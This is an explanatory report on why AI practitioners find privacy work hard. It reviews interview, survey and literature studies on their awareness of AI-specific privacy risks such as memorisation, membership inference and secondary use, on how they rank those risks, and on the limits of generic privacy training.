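# Why AI Practitioners Struggle with Privacy: Organisational Constraints, Fragmented Understanding and Inertia

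## What privacy work in AI development is and how it has been studied

Privacy work in AI development is what the people who build an AI product do to find, prevent or reduce the harm that its use of personal data could cause. Some of it is technical, such as stripping names out of a training set, but much of it is non-technical, such as writing a consent notice, filling in a risk form or arguing in a meeting that a feature should not exist. Most of the people who do it are AI practitioners (engineers, data scientists, designers, researchers and product managers) rather than privacy specialists, and privacy is one of many demands on their time.

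Since about 2019, researchers have increasingly asked AI practitioners about privacy in their work. Practitioners usually say that privacy matters and that they find the work hard to do well. Following one product from start to finish makes it easier to see where the difficulty could arise.

### One product from idea to release

Suppose a company wants to sell a meeting assistant that joins video calls, transcribes them and sends round a summary. Its makers would face decisions that are common in real products.

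The team makes its first privacy decision before collecting any data, when it decides what the assistant will do. A summary of tasks and deadlines needs only the words. A report for managers on how much each person spoke must link the words to individuals, which makes the note-taker a means of monitoring staff. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know If We’re Doing Good*, quote a designer with a similar worry about a real product. It was meant to improve employees' well-being, but its data could also show an employer how long each of them had worked.

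Next the team needs recordings. The supplier at the other end of the call, unlike the customer who bought the assistant, has not accepted any terms of service. Someone has to decide whether to notify everyone on the call and give them a chance to object, whether to keep the audio once a transcript exists, and if so, for how long.

After six months the company holds a large store of transcripts, and an engineer proposes training a model on them to improve the summaries. Customers handed over their calls to get summaries, so training on those calls without their consent is what privacy scholars call secondary use. Language models also sometimes retain pieces of their training data and reproduce them later (memorisation), so a phone number read out in one call could turn up in another customer's summary. The engineer can leave the transcripts out, ask for consent, remove identifying details,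 or train with a method that limits what the model can reveal about any one person. Each option takes time, reduces accuracy, or does both.

At larger companies the product must also pass a privacy review, an internal check usually run by a separate team. The practitioners Lee and colleagues interviewed encountered these reviews before the launch stage, when they sought approval for a product proposal and when they asked for access to training data. The makers of the meeting assistant might therefore face reviewers when they first pitch the product, again when the engineer asks for the transcripts, and once more before release.

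At release, the company must decide whether the summary goes to everyone on the invitation or only to those who attended, which employees can read the stored calls, and what to do when a participant asks it to delete everything about her. Deleting a transcript from a database is easy, but removing its influence from a model that has already trained on it is hard, so someone else has to deal with the consequences of a decision the engineer made months earlier.

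At the time, most of these decisions look like feature requests, storage settings or data queries rather than privacy decisions, and different people make them, often months apart.

### Personal data, the GDPR and the impact assessment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which is broader than many developers assume. One designer told Lee and colleagues that the team removed details like names and phone numbers from customer service records before training a chatbot on them. This is sensible, but a transcript without names is still personal data if a remark about "our head of payroll in Lyon" identifies someone.

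Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data needs a legal ground for each use, of which consent is only one. It must state its purpose, collect no more data than that purpose requires, keep the data secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. It must tell people what it does with their data and respond when they ask to see, correct or erase it. It must also build these protections into the design of its products, and assess the impact in writing before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. These duties also apply to firms outside Europe that offer services to people inside it. Most of them leave room for judgement, for example about how long to keep a call transcript or how to train a summariser.

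The written assessment is a type of privacy impact assessment (PIA), a structured report that lists a product's privacy risks and the measures planned against them. In *PRIVY*, a paper about a tool that guides non-specialists through such a report, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the PIA as traditionally a job for privacy experts. It takes a lot of labour, and in their view the standard frameworks have not been substantially updated for the risks that AI brings. A privacy review, by contrast, is a decision that other people in the company make, perhaps using the PIA, and a team can go through either without the other.

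### Awareness, motivation and ability

Suppose an engineer trains a model on customers' transcripts without asking anyone. She may not know that a model can repeat its training text. She may know but go ahead anyway, because the launch is on Friday and delaying it won't get her promoted. Or she may want to address the risk but not know which details to remove or how to tell when she has removed enough.

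Researchers call these awareness, motivation and ability barriers. The scheme comes from the Security and Privacy Acceptance Framework, which Sauvik Das and three co-authors published in 2022 after surveying research on why ordinary users take up or ignore good security and privacy practices. Lee and colleagues built their interviews around it, with one research question for each barrier, and the 2026 PRIVY paper sorts practitioners' difficulties in the same way. Hao-Ping Lee is the first author of both studies and Das is a co-author, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of the scheme. Under the framework, behaviour changes only when all three barriers are overcome. If that is right, a course that only teaches engineers about memorisation would probably achieve little.

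The framework fits a person choosing a password better than it fits an employee. The 2024 study's list of things that reduce motivation includes having no say in decisions and working at a company where another team owns privacy, which are facts about the company. An engineer whose manager overrules her does not lack motivation in any ordinary sense. A "motivation barrier" reported in this literature may therefore reflect the company's motivation rather than the practitioner's.

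### The main studies

Most of the evidence on how practitioners fare comes from four studies: the 2024 interviews by Lee's group; a European interview study, *We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025); an online survey, *Ethics in the Age of AI* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2023); and a literature review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026).

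| Study | Who or what it covers | Method | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2024) | 35 practitioners at 25 companies | 31 interviews, one of them with a team of five | Privacy work on one consumer AI product |
| Klymenko and colleagues | 25 technical developers across 12 European countries | 25 interviews, June to August 2024 | AI privacy risks and measures against them |
| Pant and colleagues | 100 practitioners worldwide | Online survey of 15 questions, October 2022 to February 2023 | AI ethics, with privacy as one of eight principles |
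| Deng and colleagues | 161 empirical studies, up to August 2025 | Literature review | Responsible AI in industry, privacy included |

Lee and colleagues asked each participant to think of one consumer product on which they or their team had done privacy work. They then asked how the participant defined privacy for that product, what encouraged or discouraged the work, and what tools were available. They deliberately gave no examples of AI-specific risks, so anything participants raised was unprompted. Eighteen of the 35 participants came through university alumni networks, nine through social media and eight from the researchers' own contacts. Most worked for North American or European companies. All had already taken part in discussions of user privacy, a requirement that the researchers concede may have skewed the sample towards people who know more about privacy than most. If these people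 have gaps in their knowledge, colleagues who never attend such discussions probably have larger ones.

For the European study, Klymenko and colleagues sought only technical people, partly to exclude the business perspective of designers and product managers. They contacted more than 150 people on LinkedIn, exchanged emails with 45 and interviewed 17, then added eight from personal contacts and referrals. The group was senior, with 14 of the 25 having at least ten years' experience with AI and 13 holding doctorates. Each interview began with open questions. The researchers then asked the developer to rank five categories of privacy risk by urgency, and afterwards showed them a list of possible protective measures.

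Participants received the full interview guide in advance, which the researchers acknowledge may have increased their tendency to give socially acceptable answers. Google partly funded the study, and three of its six authors are Google employees. Nothing in the published method suggests that this biased the results, but it is relevant to the developers' comments on how much responsibility belongs to large AI providers.

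Pant and colleagues surveyed a very different group. Advertising on LinkedIn and Twitter brought in only 17 usable responses, so they recruited the other 83 respondents through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. Prolific let them filter for people employed in information technology, but they had to rely on respondents' own reports of their AI experience. Of the 100 respondents, 71 reported two years or less, so comparing their answers with those of the European developers largely means comparing beginners with experienced practitioners.

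The survey's percentages are also easy to misread. The survey paper reports that the "majority" of participants were aware of the privacy principle and gives the figure as 18.03%. The ten percentages in that chart add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the boxes ticked rather than of respondents. Sixty-four ticks out of 355 would give 18.03%, and the other nine figures fit the same total. If so, about 64 of the 100 respondents ticked privacy, which is a majority.

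The review by Deng and colleagues is the broadest source and the least specific to privacy. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and general academic databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that involved industry practitioners and dealt with AI, which excludes older research on privacy in ordinary software development. The resulting 161 papers cover fairness, transparency, safety and several other topics as well as privacy. They include papers by Pant and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, so any agreement between the review and those papers is partly repetition.

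Some of the review's descriptive statistics are inconsistent. It gives the share of studies with participants from the United States as about 80% in one place and 38.42% in another. The standard deviation it gives for interview sample sizes, 25.79, is impossible for the stated range of 12 to 55 people. These errors don't affect the review's main themes, which are based on reading the papers, but the exact shares are unreliable. The studies still clearly lean towards Western countries, as only nine included anyone from Asia.

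### Where the four-part diagnosis comes from

In the background section of the 2026 PRIVY paper, Lee and colleagues write that AI practitioners struggle with privacy because of limited training, a fragmented understanding of privacy, inadequate foresight and organisational inertia. They credit this finding to Pant and colleagues, citing *Ethics in the Age of AI*, the survey of 100 practitioners.

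In that survey, Pant and colleagues asked about AI ethics in general rather than privacy specifically. They used the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, one of which is "privacy protection and security". The challenges they report come from an open question about the main barriers to incorporating ethics in AI. By their count, 41% of respondents said that people are biased, which was the most common human-related answer.

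Of the four parts, foresight closely matches what respondents wrote. "Lack of foresight" is one of the survey's headings, and under it respondents say that they cannot predict what an AI system will do or what will follow from it. Fragmented understanding corresponds to a heading on the lack of a common perception, but the disagreement there was about the meaning of ethics. Limited training fairly summarises two results. Respondents complained of a lack of knowledge, and in a separate question 34 of the 100 said that formal education or training had helped them only slightly or not at all in dealing with ethics.

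Organisational inertia is the explanation that the survey supports least. The survey groups challenges into general, technology-related and human-related, and inertia is not among them. The closest challenges it lists are shortage of money, shortage of time, and the temptation to put profit before ethics, which it classes under human nature. None of these is inertia in the usual sense, where established routines persist even though people inside the organisation see a need to change them.

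Other research better supports the claim that organisations hinder practitioners. Deng and colleagues count more than 120 papers that mention companies giving responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Low priority at one moment does not show that organisations fail to change, however. That would take follow-up studies, and few researchers have done them. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This suggests that organisations have not stood completely still, though it concerns ethics in general and provides little evidence about privacy routines.

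The four-part diagnosis is therefore best treated as a summary by people who know the field. It is a reasonable list of places to look, but it is not a measured result about privacy, and each part needs its own evidence.

### What interviews and surveys can establish

Counts in interview studies are easy to misread. When Lee and colleagues write "2/35" beside secondary use, they mean that two of the 35 participants mentioned it while defining privacy. The other 33 may also have known about it, and most would presumably have had a view if asked whether a company may train a model on its customers' calls. The European developers, by contrast, had the risk categories in front of them for much of the conversation. Counts from the two studies therefore cannot be compared, and neither study's counts estimate how common anything is across the industry.

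The three studies of practitioners also rely on people's own accounts of their work, and none involved inspecting the products, code or review files. Lee and colleagues point out that companies have reason to be guarded, since bad privacy practice can cause a media storm while good practice rarely earns praise, and their participants spoke within the limits of their employment agreements. Admissions therefore probably deserve somewhat more trust than assurances, because an engineer gains little by admitting that her team leaves privacy until last, whereas her employer would want to hear her say "we are fully compliant". However, people are more comfortable blaming their organisation than themselves, and blame for the organisation is a large part of what these studies report.

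Interviews can show how a difficulty arises and how people reason their way around it, but they are poor at showing what would happen if the difficulty went away. For example, interviews can establish that practitioners want more training, but finding out whether training would change what they release takes an experiment, or at least observation of their work. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. The PRIVY experiment, which came out after the review's cut-off date, is one of the few direct tests of a remedy. It involved 24 practitioners working on product ideas that the researchers had supplied.

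## How practitioners understand the privacy risks of AI

Many of the privacy risks in AI products are old. Companies lost customer records and sold mailing lists long before AI. But AI also creates new ways for personal data to leak and makes some familiar abuses practical on a large scale. Setting out these changes first helps in judging whether practitioners understand them.

### Risks that AI adds or worsens

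Memorisation is the risk researchers have studied most. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and co-authors planted unusual strings, known as canaries, in a language model's training data and then got the trained model to reproduce them. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, describes this kind of memorisation as unintended because it does not help a model generalise. People whose details are rare in the data are most at risk, such as the one caller in the meeting assistant's archive who reads out a phone number.

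It is less clear how much of this happens in practice. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examined strings that earlier work had reported as memorised by Pythia-1B, a small open model. The strings included licence agreements, passages from books, code and predictable patterns, but no sensitive personal details. Most were so predictable that a model trained on entirely different data could have produced them, so a repeated sentence is not always a privacy leak. But the study covered one small model trained on public text, so it is weak evidence about a company that trains on its own customers' calls, which routinely contain phone numbers and diagnoses.

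Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on slightly better than new ones, so an attacker who already holds someone's record can feed it to the model and check whether the response is unusually confident. If a clinic trained the model only on its addiction patients, knowing that someone's record was in the training data is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

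A model can also work out things that nobody disclosed. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that such risks are more pressing than memorisation. In one of their examples, a model deduces someone's location from an apparently anonymous photo. In another, ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web at length, finds the name of a person's cat in a comment inside a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes an auditing tool that simulates a well-informed snooper and measures how much AI can piece together about someone from public traces. A running club's results, a photo of a street and a complaint about a school may each be harmless, but together they could be enough to find someone's home.

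An AI system's inference about a person can do harm even when it is wrong. If hiring software infers from an applicant's face that she is dishonest, she loses the job whether or not she is.

Secondary use was common before AI, but training gives companies a new reason for it, since almost any store of text or images is useful for training a model. In 2022 a Californian artist with a rare medical condition found photos that she believed came from her private medical record in LAION, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. She had not consented. Chatbots are a less clear-cut case. Mireshghallah and Li report that Anthropic had promised not to train on consumers' chats by default, but in September 2025 began training on them unless the user opted out. It also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out. OpenAI already trained by default on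 chats from free and individual paid accounts. Mireshghallah and Li regard this as a redefinition of consent that traditional privacy frameworks would not recognise. The companies could reply that users can opt out, so the disagreement is over whether failing to do so amounts to consent.

Agents, which are models that query databases, call other software and act for a user, create more places where data can leak. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, point out that an agent can reveal personal data at several stages of a task: when it queries a database, when it processes the results, when it saves something to memory and when it contacts another agent. Checking only the final answer would miss all of these leaks. Lahjouji and Colaco also found no benchmark that tests an agent across all of these channels under a single privacy policy.

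Researchers have studied some of these risks far more than others. Mireshghallah and Li analysed 1,322 privacy papers from leading machine learning, language and security conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection against chat leaks. The rest covered inference, profile-building and leaks through agents. Theirs is a position paper, and others might classify the papers differently, but a gap this large would probably remain. The gap also affects awareness, because practitioners who follow the research will mostly have read about memorisation.

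### The 12-type taxonomy

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a more systematic list in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* Their baseline for how people understood privacy before modern AI was a taxonomy of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006. From a database of AI controversies that journalism professionals maintain, they then collected 321 incidents in which a real AI product had put its users' privacy at risk. Lee and two of the co-authors also worked on the 2024 interview study.

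For each incident, the researchers decided whether AI had created the risk, exacerbated it, or not meaningfully changed it. AI creates a risk when its capabilities or requirements fundamentally enable it, as with deepfake pornography. It exacerbates a risk when it is not the root cause but increases the risk's scale, scope, frequency or intensity, as when software can identify people even from low-quality images. The researchers identified twelve types of risk. Eleven come from Solove, and the new one is physiognomy, the use of AI to guess things like sexual orientation from someone's physical features.

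Applied to the meeting assistant, the twelve types might look like this.

| Risk | Meaning | Possible form in the meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording people | Recording every call by default to gather training data |
| Identification | Linking data to a particular person | Recognising an unnamed caller by voice |
| Aggregation | Combining pieces of data to learn more than each one shows | Working out that a colleague is pregnant from remarks in several calls |
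| Physiognomy | Inferring character or traits from physical features | Scoring callers' honesty from their faces |
| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | Training on transcripts that customers supplied for summaries |
| Exclusion | Giving people no notice of, or say over, the use of their data | Offering the supplier on the call no way to object |
| Insecurity | Protecting data badly | Leaving the transcript store open to outsiders |
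| Exposure | Revealing what people normally keep hidden, such as the body | Letting someone generate a fake nude from the video |
| Distortion | Spreading false information about someone | Attributing an offensive remark to the wrong caller |
| Disclosure | Revealing or sharing someone's data improperly | Sending a summary that mentions an illness to the whole invitation list |
| Increased accessibility | Making sensitive information easier for more people to reach | Letting any employee search years of calls |
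| Intrusion | Disturbing someone's solitude | Listening on in a home office after the call ends |

The taxonomy classifies harms, so it omits memorisation and membership inference, which are technical mechanisms. A model that recites a caller's phone number would most naturally count as disclosure. Separating harms from mechanisms is useful for a product team because the caller suffers the same harm whether her number came from a model or a misaddressed email, but the engineer needs a different fix for each.

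Because the taxonomy is based on reported incidents, it avoids speculation but covers only harms that someone noticed. Journalists would probably never hear about a successful membership inference attack, for example. The database's privacy labels are also incomplete. The researchers checked a random 69 of the 685 cases that had no privacy label and found privacy risks in 11 of them, which suggests that about 100 more relevant cases went unexamined. None of the 11 involved a new type of risk, and the researchers took this as a sign that their list was complete. That inference is reasonable for common risks, but 11 cases are too few to rule out a rare one. Their copy of the database also dates from August 2023, before agents were widely used.

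Privacy specialists have taken an interest in the list. *Shaping the future*, an article from the IAPP, the main association of privacy professionals, introduces it to readers trying to work out how to approach AI. Researchers have to ask product teams to find out whether they think in similar terms.

### What practitioners named without prompting

Lee and colleagues sorted the definitions of privacy that participants gave in the 2024 interviews into Solove's categories. Insecurity was the most common, raised by 14 of the 35 participants, who talked about leaks, storage and who inside the company could open which data. Ten raised identification. Most of their examples concerned names and numbers left in training data, though one technical lead said that nobody should be able to trace a behaviour back to a single person, which is close to the idea behind differential privacy. Four raised exclusion,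 including a product director whose team deletes a customer's information when the customer leaves or asks. Three raised surveillance. Two raised secondary use, including an engineer who wanted clothing shoppers' data to be used only for clothing recommendations.

All five concerns are about how a company collects and handles data. The types of risk missing from these definitions mostly concern how a product then affects people, such as by making false claims about them, revealing things about them or judging them by their faces. A team that defined privacy this way would secure the meeting assistant's stored transcripts and remove phone numbers, but might never check what the summaries include about people.

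Participants also did not mention how AI worsens the concerns they did raise. Lee and colleagues give three examples. Exclusion gets worse because it is hard for anyone to control how a language model uses text that its makers scraped from the web. Secondary use becomes easy to commit by accident because developers often adapt an existing model to a new purpose, which the original consent may not cover. And an attacker can sometimes reconstruct raw training data from a finished model, even if the database is secure.

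Lee and colleagues conclude that practitioners are "largely unaware" of privacy threats that AI creates or exacerbates. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because nobody prompted the participants and the finding rests on what they failed to bring up. The five counts add up to 33 mentions among 35 people, so at least two participants named none of the five. When asked how they defined privacy for a product, people seem to give one main answer and stop. An engineer who said "secure storage" may also have known about data reconstruction.

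Other parts of the same interviews suggest that some participants knew more. The technical lead who talked about tracing behaviour later pointed out that a postcode can stand in for race, which clearly describes how a model infers a sensitive trait. An engineer described abandoning a product idea because users had not consented to the new use of their data. Neither remark came in answer to the question about defining privacy.

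The participants' products may also partly explain why they said little about AI-specific privacy risks. The interviews took place before October 2023, when the taxonomy paper cited their results, and the most common technology in the products was the recommender system. Someone building clothing recommendations had little reason to mention language models that reproduce their training text. When Lee and colleagues first report the result, they offer a second explanation: companies' privacy structures are generic and do not prompt anyone to consider AI. In the discussion section, they largely drop this explanation and keep low awareness as the reason.

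Recruitment favoured people who already discussed user privacy at work, so AI-specific risks should have come to mind more readily for them than for other practitioners.

The interviews are fairly good evidence of which risks practitioners think of unprompted, but poor evidence of what they know. What they think of unprompted may matter more for a product's safety, because teams usually plan features without a researcher there to list the risks. The distinction also affects the likely remedy. Someone who has never heard of data reconstruction needs teaching, but someone who has heard of it and does not connect it with their own product may only need a well-timed question.

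### How European developers ranked the risks

Klymenko and colleagues asked their 25 developers open questions before prompting them. Most saw AI privacy risks as amplified versions of existing ones. Ten blamed easier access to AI, because people who do not understand what happens to their data can now use it. Ten pointed to more capable models. One of them said he could have crawled the web for data just as easily a decade ago, but had no reason to because he had no model to feed it to. Seven mentioned the value of the data, since what people type into a language model is both sensitive and useful for training.

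The researchers then showed each developer five categories of risk with short descriptions. Data management covers the collection and storage of training data. Memorisation and leakage is the risk described earlier. Unintended downstream use means using people's prompts and metadata in ways they did not expect, so it overlaps heavily with secondary use. Adversarial inference and inversion covers deliberate attacks on a model, including membership inference. Misuse means harmful applications such as deepfakes.

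Many of the developers knew about memorisation and repeated well-known examples from recent papers. Adversarial attacks were less familiar, and the researchers suspect that some people ranked them low because they were unsure what the category covered. Unintended downstream use drew the fewest comments. Secondary use was also the least mentioned concern in the American-led interviews, where participants were not prompted. Two unconnected research groups using different methods found little discussion of it, which is stronger evidence of a blind spot than either result alone. Only three of the 25 developers ranked the risk first, which makes it less likely that they said little because they found it obvious.

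Here is how the developers ranked the five categories, with 1 as the most urgent.

| Category | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse via harmful applications | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2.72 |
| Data management | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2.76 |
| Memorisation and leakage | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Unintended downstream use | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial inference and inversion | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3.28 |

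The 25 developers produced 23 different orderings, which Klymenko and colleagues cite as evidence that there is no consensus. They did not test this statistically, but the published figures are enough to do so, and the calculation below was made for this report. Five categories can be arranged in 120 ways. If every developer had picked an arrangement at random, the expected number of different orderings would be about 22.7, so 23 is about what chance would produce. If all 25 had agreed on the most urgent risk and ordered the other four at random, the expected number would be about 16.

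A Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, leads to the same conclusion. Its statistic is 12n/(k(k + 1)) multiplied by the sum of the squared distances between each average rank and the midpoint, where n is the number of people and k the number of categories. The midpoint here is 3, and the distances are 0.28, 0.24, 0, 0.24 and 0.28. Their squares add up to 0.272, which multiplied by 10 gives a statistic of 2.72. With 4 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.61, meaning that if developers had no shared preference, differences at least this large would still occur about 61% of the time.

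The sample shows no detectable consensus, but it's too small to rule out a modest one among European developers. With 25 developers, there would be about a four in five chance of detecting a shared preference only if the true average ranks ran from roughly 2.3 to 3.7, about two and a half times the spread in the table.

Klymenko and colleagues also describe a "clear top-3", because misuse, data management and memorisation each received seven first-place votes, but this is doubtful. A chi-squared test on the first-place votes gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is not strong evidence that developers favour these three categories. Memorisation in particular does not look like a shared priority, because developers were divided on it. Twelve placed it fourth or fifth, more than for any other category, and only two placed it in the middle.

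None of this means that individual developers were guessing. A statistical test cannot tell 25 people with no opinion from 25 people with firm and conflicting ones, and the interviews strongly suggest the latter. Klymenko and colleagues identified several patterns in the reasons people gave:

- Some ranked a risk higher if it causes others. Five developers said that bad data management leads to further privacy problems.
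- Some thought accidental harm worse than deliberate harm.
- Some ranked technically difficult attacks lower, because few people could carry them out.
- Some ranked a risk according to their setting, since a company handling employee records worries about different things from an individual user.
- Some ranked a risk lower if solutions already exist.
- A few were influenced by a recent incident.

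People who agree on the facts can apply these rules and reach opposite rankings. One senior privacy engineer ranked data management last because companies know how to do it, while other developers saw it as the foundation of everything else. These views are compatible because the engineer was considering how much work remains, and the developers how much damage a failure would cause.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers worded the question. On the form, they asked which risk was "most urgent to address / most harmful", as though these were the same, and in the interview guide they asked which posed "the greatest risk". They also deliberately left open whether they meant the user's, the developer's or the business's risk. Misuse may owe its narrow lead partly to general worries about AI, since developers who ranked it highly often talked about fake news and propaganda,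 which are serious but are not mainly privacy harms.

Still, the lack of a common standard matters because product teams face the same vague question when they decide what to fix before release. If each engineer applies a different rule, the outcome will depend on who is in the meeting. Klymenko and colleagues found no more agreement among people with similar education, experience or company size, although with 25 participants those groups are very small.

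The rule about difficult attacks also becomes less reliable over time. One developer ranked adversarial attacks as least urgent because, in 2024, "you need some skills to do that". But Mireshghallah and Li argue that models are making surveillance available to people without skills. A developer who reasons this way needs to re-check the premise with every new generation of models.

### Awareness since 2019

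Pant and colleagues found a similar split over how hard privacy is. They asked 100 respondents to rate how challenging each of eight AI ethics principles was to follow. Privacy was very challenging for 26%, just behind human-centred values at 27%, but not at all challenging for 12%, the highest share for any principle. The survey did not ask people to explain these ratings. Some of the 12 may have worked on products that use no personal data. Others may think of privacy as deleting names and phone numbers, which would make it look easy. The second explanation is quite plausible because most respondents had two years' experience or less.

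Deng and colleagues' review distinguishes awareness, which means recognising that an issue exists and matters to one's organisation, from knowledge, which means having the concrete skills to deal with it. They report clear progress on awareness. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some who believed their work raised no ethical issues. More recent studies mostly find people who can explain why these things matter, whether or not dealing with them is their job.

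The rise in concern for responsible AI is less encouraging for privacy than it appears, because much of the evidence is about other topics. For example, more practitioners rated fairness as important in a 2024 survey than in a comparable 2019 study. Privacy was an exception in the early research because developers already knew about it from the GDPR and California's privacy law, but they usually thought of it as a matter for software in general. In 2019 they lacked awareness of what AI changes about privacy, and a general rise in concern for responsible AI does not show that this gap has closed.

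An earlier survey also suggests that high concern for privacy can coexist with a lack of ethical knowledge. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers between September 2021 and April 2022. Of these, 69.7% endorsed privacy as a significant principle, and 81.8% named lack of ethical knowledge as a challenge, the most common answer.

Deng and colleagues write that privacy was the top concern in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. This looks slightly overstated, because one of the four appears to be the survey by Khan and colleagues, in which privacy came third, behind transparency (77.8%) and accountability (71.7%). A safer claim is that privacy consistently ranks near the top.

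Privacy is also a higher priority for some people than for others. European practitioners in the reviewed studies were consistently more aware of responsible AI issues, and often credited EU rules. One study that compared Chinese and American practitioners found the Chinese group more optimistic about big data, and Deng and colleagues suggest that wider acceptance of government surveillance contributed to low awareness of privacy. Another study found that the American public gave privacy a higher priority than practitioners did, which is a reason for teams to be cautious about assuming that users share their priorities.

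Practitioners' knowledge has lagged behind their awareness. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people whose job includes responsible AI often lack the expertise to do it well, partly because of the training they receive. Deng and colleagues add that generative AI has widened the gap. User researchers and policy officers told interviewers that these systems were harder to understand than older classification models and took more technical knowledge to evaluate. Agents will probably widen the gap again. None of the five categories that Klymenko and colleagues drew up for the summer of 2024 was about the information an agent might pass on while doing its job.

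## What privacy training gives practitioners and what it leaves out

Of the 35 practitioners Lee and colleagues interviewed for their 2024 study, 18 mentioned company-wide privacy training, more than mentioned any other kind of help. The training was typically mandatory, and employees took it when they joined the company, once a year or several times a year. Participants often found it too generic to help much in building AI products. One software engineer said it offered "nothing but a general concept".

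Eleven participants wanted to be taught the rules and design examples that apply to their own work. A product director had met people who misunderstood the GDPR or California's privacy law and whose designs were worse as a result. Six participants, including a user researcher whose team preferred to "do something and ask questions later", described a company-wide lack of privacy education. These six may overlap with the 18, since someone can take an annual course and still think the company teaches nothing useful.

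Privacy courses have good reason to be general. When everyone in a company takes the same one, it can cover only what salespeople, recruiters and engineers all need, such as what counts as personal data and whom to tell about a leak. A new engineer who has never thought of a voice recording as personal data may learn something important from it.

Practitioners receive general privacy advice whether they want it or not, but they usually have to look for advice that fits their product. Lee and colleagues note that privacy experts and design documents can help with a particular task, but only when someone consults them. Only developer tools and checklists were both mandatory and specific to the task, and three participants mentioned each.

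### From the course to a design decision

Suppose an energy supplier wants its chatbot to sound more like its best human agents. A team plans to fine-tune the chatbot's model, which means training it further, on three years of customer-service records. Everyone on the team has passed the annual privacy course.

Someone first has to notice that the plan raises a privacy question. The team receives the plan as a request for better replies. Nobody is collecting new data or sending any outside the company, and the team already has permission to open the records, so the job doesn't resemble the leaks and careless emails that a general privacy course warns about.

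If someone does notice, the obvious question is whether the records contain personal data. They do, so the team strips out names and phone numbers, as the chatbot designer in the 2024 interviews did. The risks of secondary use and memorisation remain. Customers who wrote in about a bill may not have agreed to their messages being used for training, and the model may repeat a message that identifies its writer without naming her, such as a complaint that her ex-husband, the village's only doctor, keeps cancelling her account.

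The team could ask an expert, but Lee and colleagues point out that experts and reference documents depend on the practitioner being able to "ask the right question". If the team asks whether it may use anonymised records to improve the chatbot, a lawyer could reasonably say yes, because the question assumes that the records are anonymous. The team may not ask at all. One machine learning engineer said their team went to the legal experts "whenever we are confused", and this team isn't confused, because it thinks it has dealt with the problem.

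Even with the right answer, someone still has to decide which messages to exclude, how to test whether the model repeats them, and what to do when a customer asks for deletion after training has finished. A general course can hardly teach how to make these decisions.

Teams can also convince themselves that they don't need to look for privacy risks. A data scientist told Lee and colleagues that privacy discussions about a recommender system were infrequent, partly because much of the work derived from earlier work of the same type. Lee and colleagues warn that a derivative product can still involve secondary use of data.

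*Sorry for bugging you so much* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes developers struggling at this stage, though with ordinary software rather than AI. The researchers paid 30 professional developers in Germany to work on an app for booking doctors' appointments. Three of the tasks raised GDPR issues: deleting a user's data, letting doctors search past treatments, and emailing advertisements to users. The researchers did not mention privacy to ten developers, told another ten to comply with privacy rules, and gave the last ten the same instructions and the option to message a privacy expert.

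| Group | Fully compliant solutions, out of a possible 30 | Partly compliant solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 | 2 |
| Told to comply | 3 | 3 |
| Told to comply, with an expert available | 7 | 1 |

The middle group is the closest to employees who have taken a general course, since they knew that privacy mattered but not where it would come up. If anything, the comparison overstates the benefit of a course, because these developers had the reminder in front of them, while employees have to remember their training. Most of the group still failed. With ten people in each group, though, the gap between one success and three could easily be due to chance.

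Before the deletion task, the researchers had the developers repair the app's backup function, so they would know the backups existed. Twenty-five developers then deleted the user from the live database, but only three fully cleared the backups as well. In interviews afterwards, ten said that the backups needed clearing, but only two of those ten had done it. Some of the other eight may have thought of it only when the interviewer asked about privacy, while others may have known and found it too much trouble. Training would help these two groups in different ways, but the study's results don't distinguish them.

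Having an expert available was of limited help because only four of the ten developers used the chat. Some developers worried about being a burden, and in most conversations they asked the expert to confirm a solution rather than to give guidance. But one developer asked whether the backups needed clearing, and then cleared them. The study took place in a laboratory with an unfamiliar app, so developers who know their own product and colleagues might do better.

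### What people in different roles report

Practitioners give formal education middling ratings. In the 2023 survey by Pant and colleagues, 43% of the 100 respondents said that formal education or training prepared them moderately well to deal with AI ethics. Another 13% said very well and 10% extremely well, while 17% said slightly well and 17% not at all. The question was about ethics in general and combined university with workplace training, so the answers are weak evidence about company privacy courses.

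Respondents had also learned about ethics from other sources. Based on the published percentages, about 63 of the 100 credited workplace rules and policies for their awareness, and about 54 credited the news and other media. Practitioners may therefore be learning nearly as much from journalists as from their employers, at least about which problems exist.

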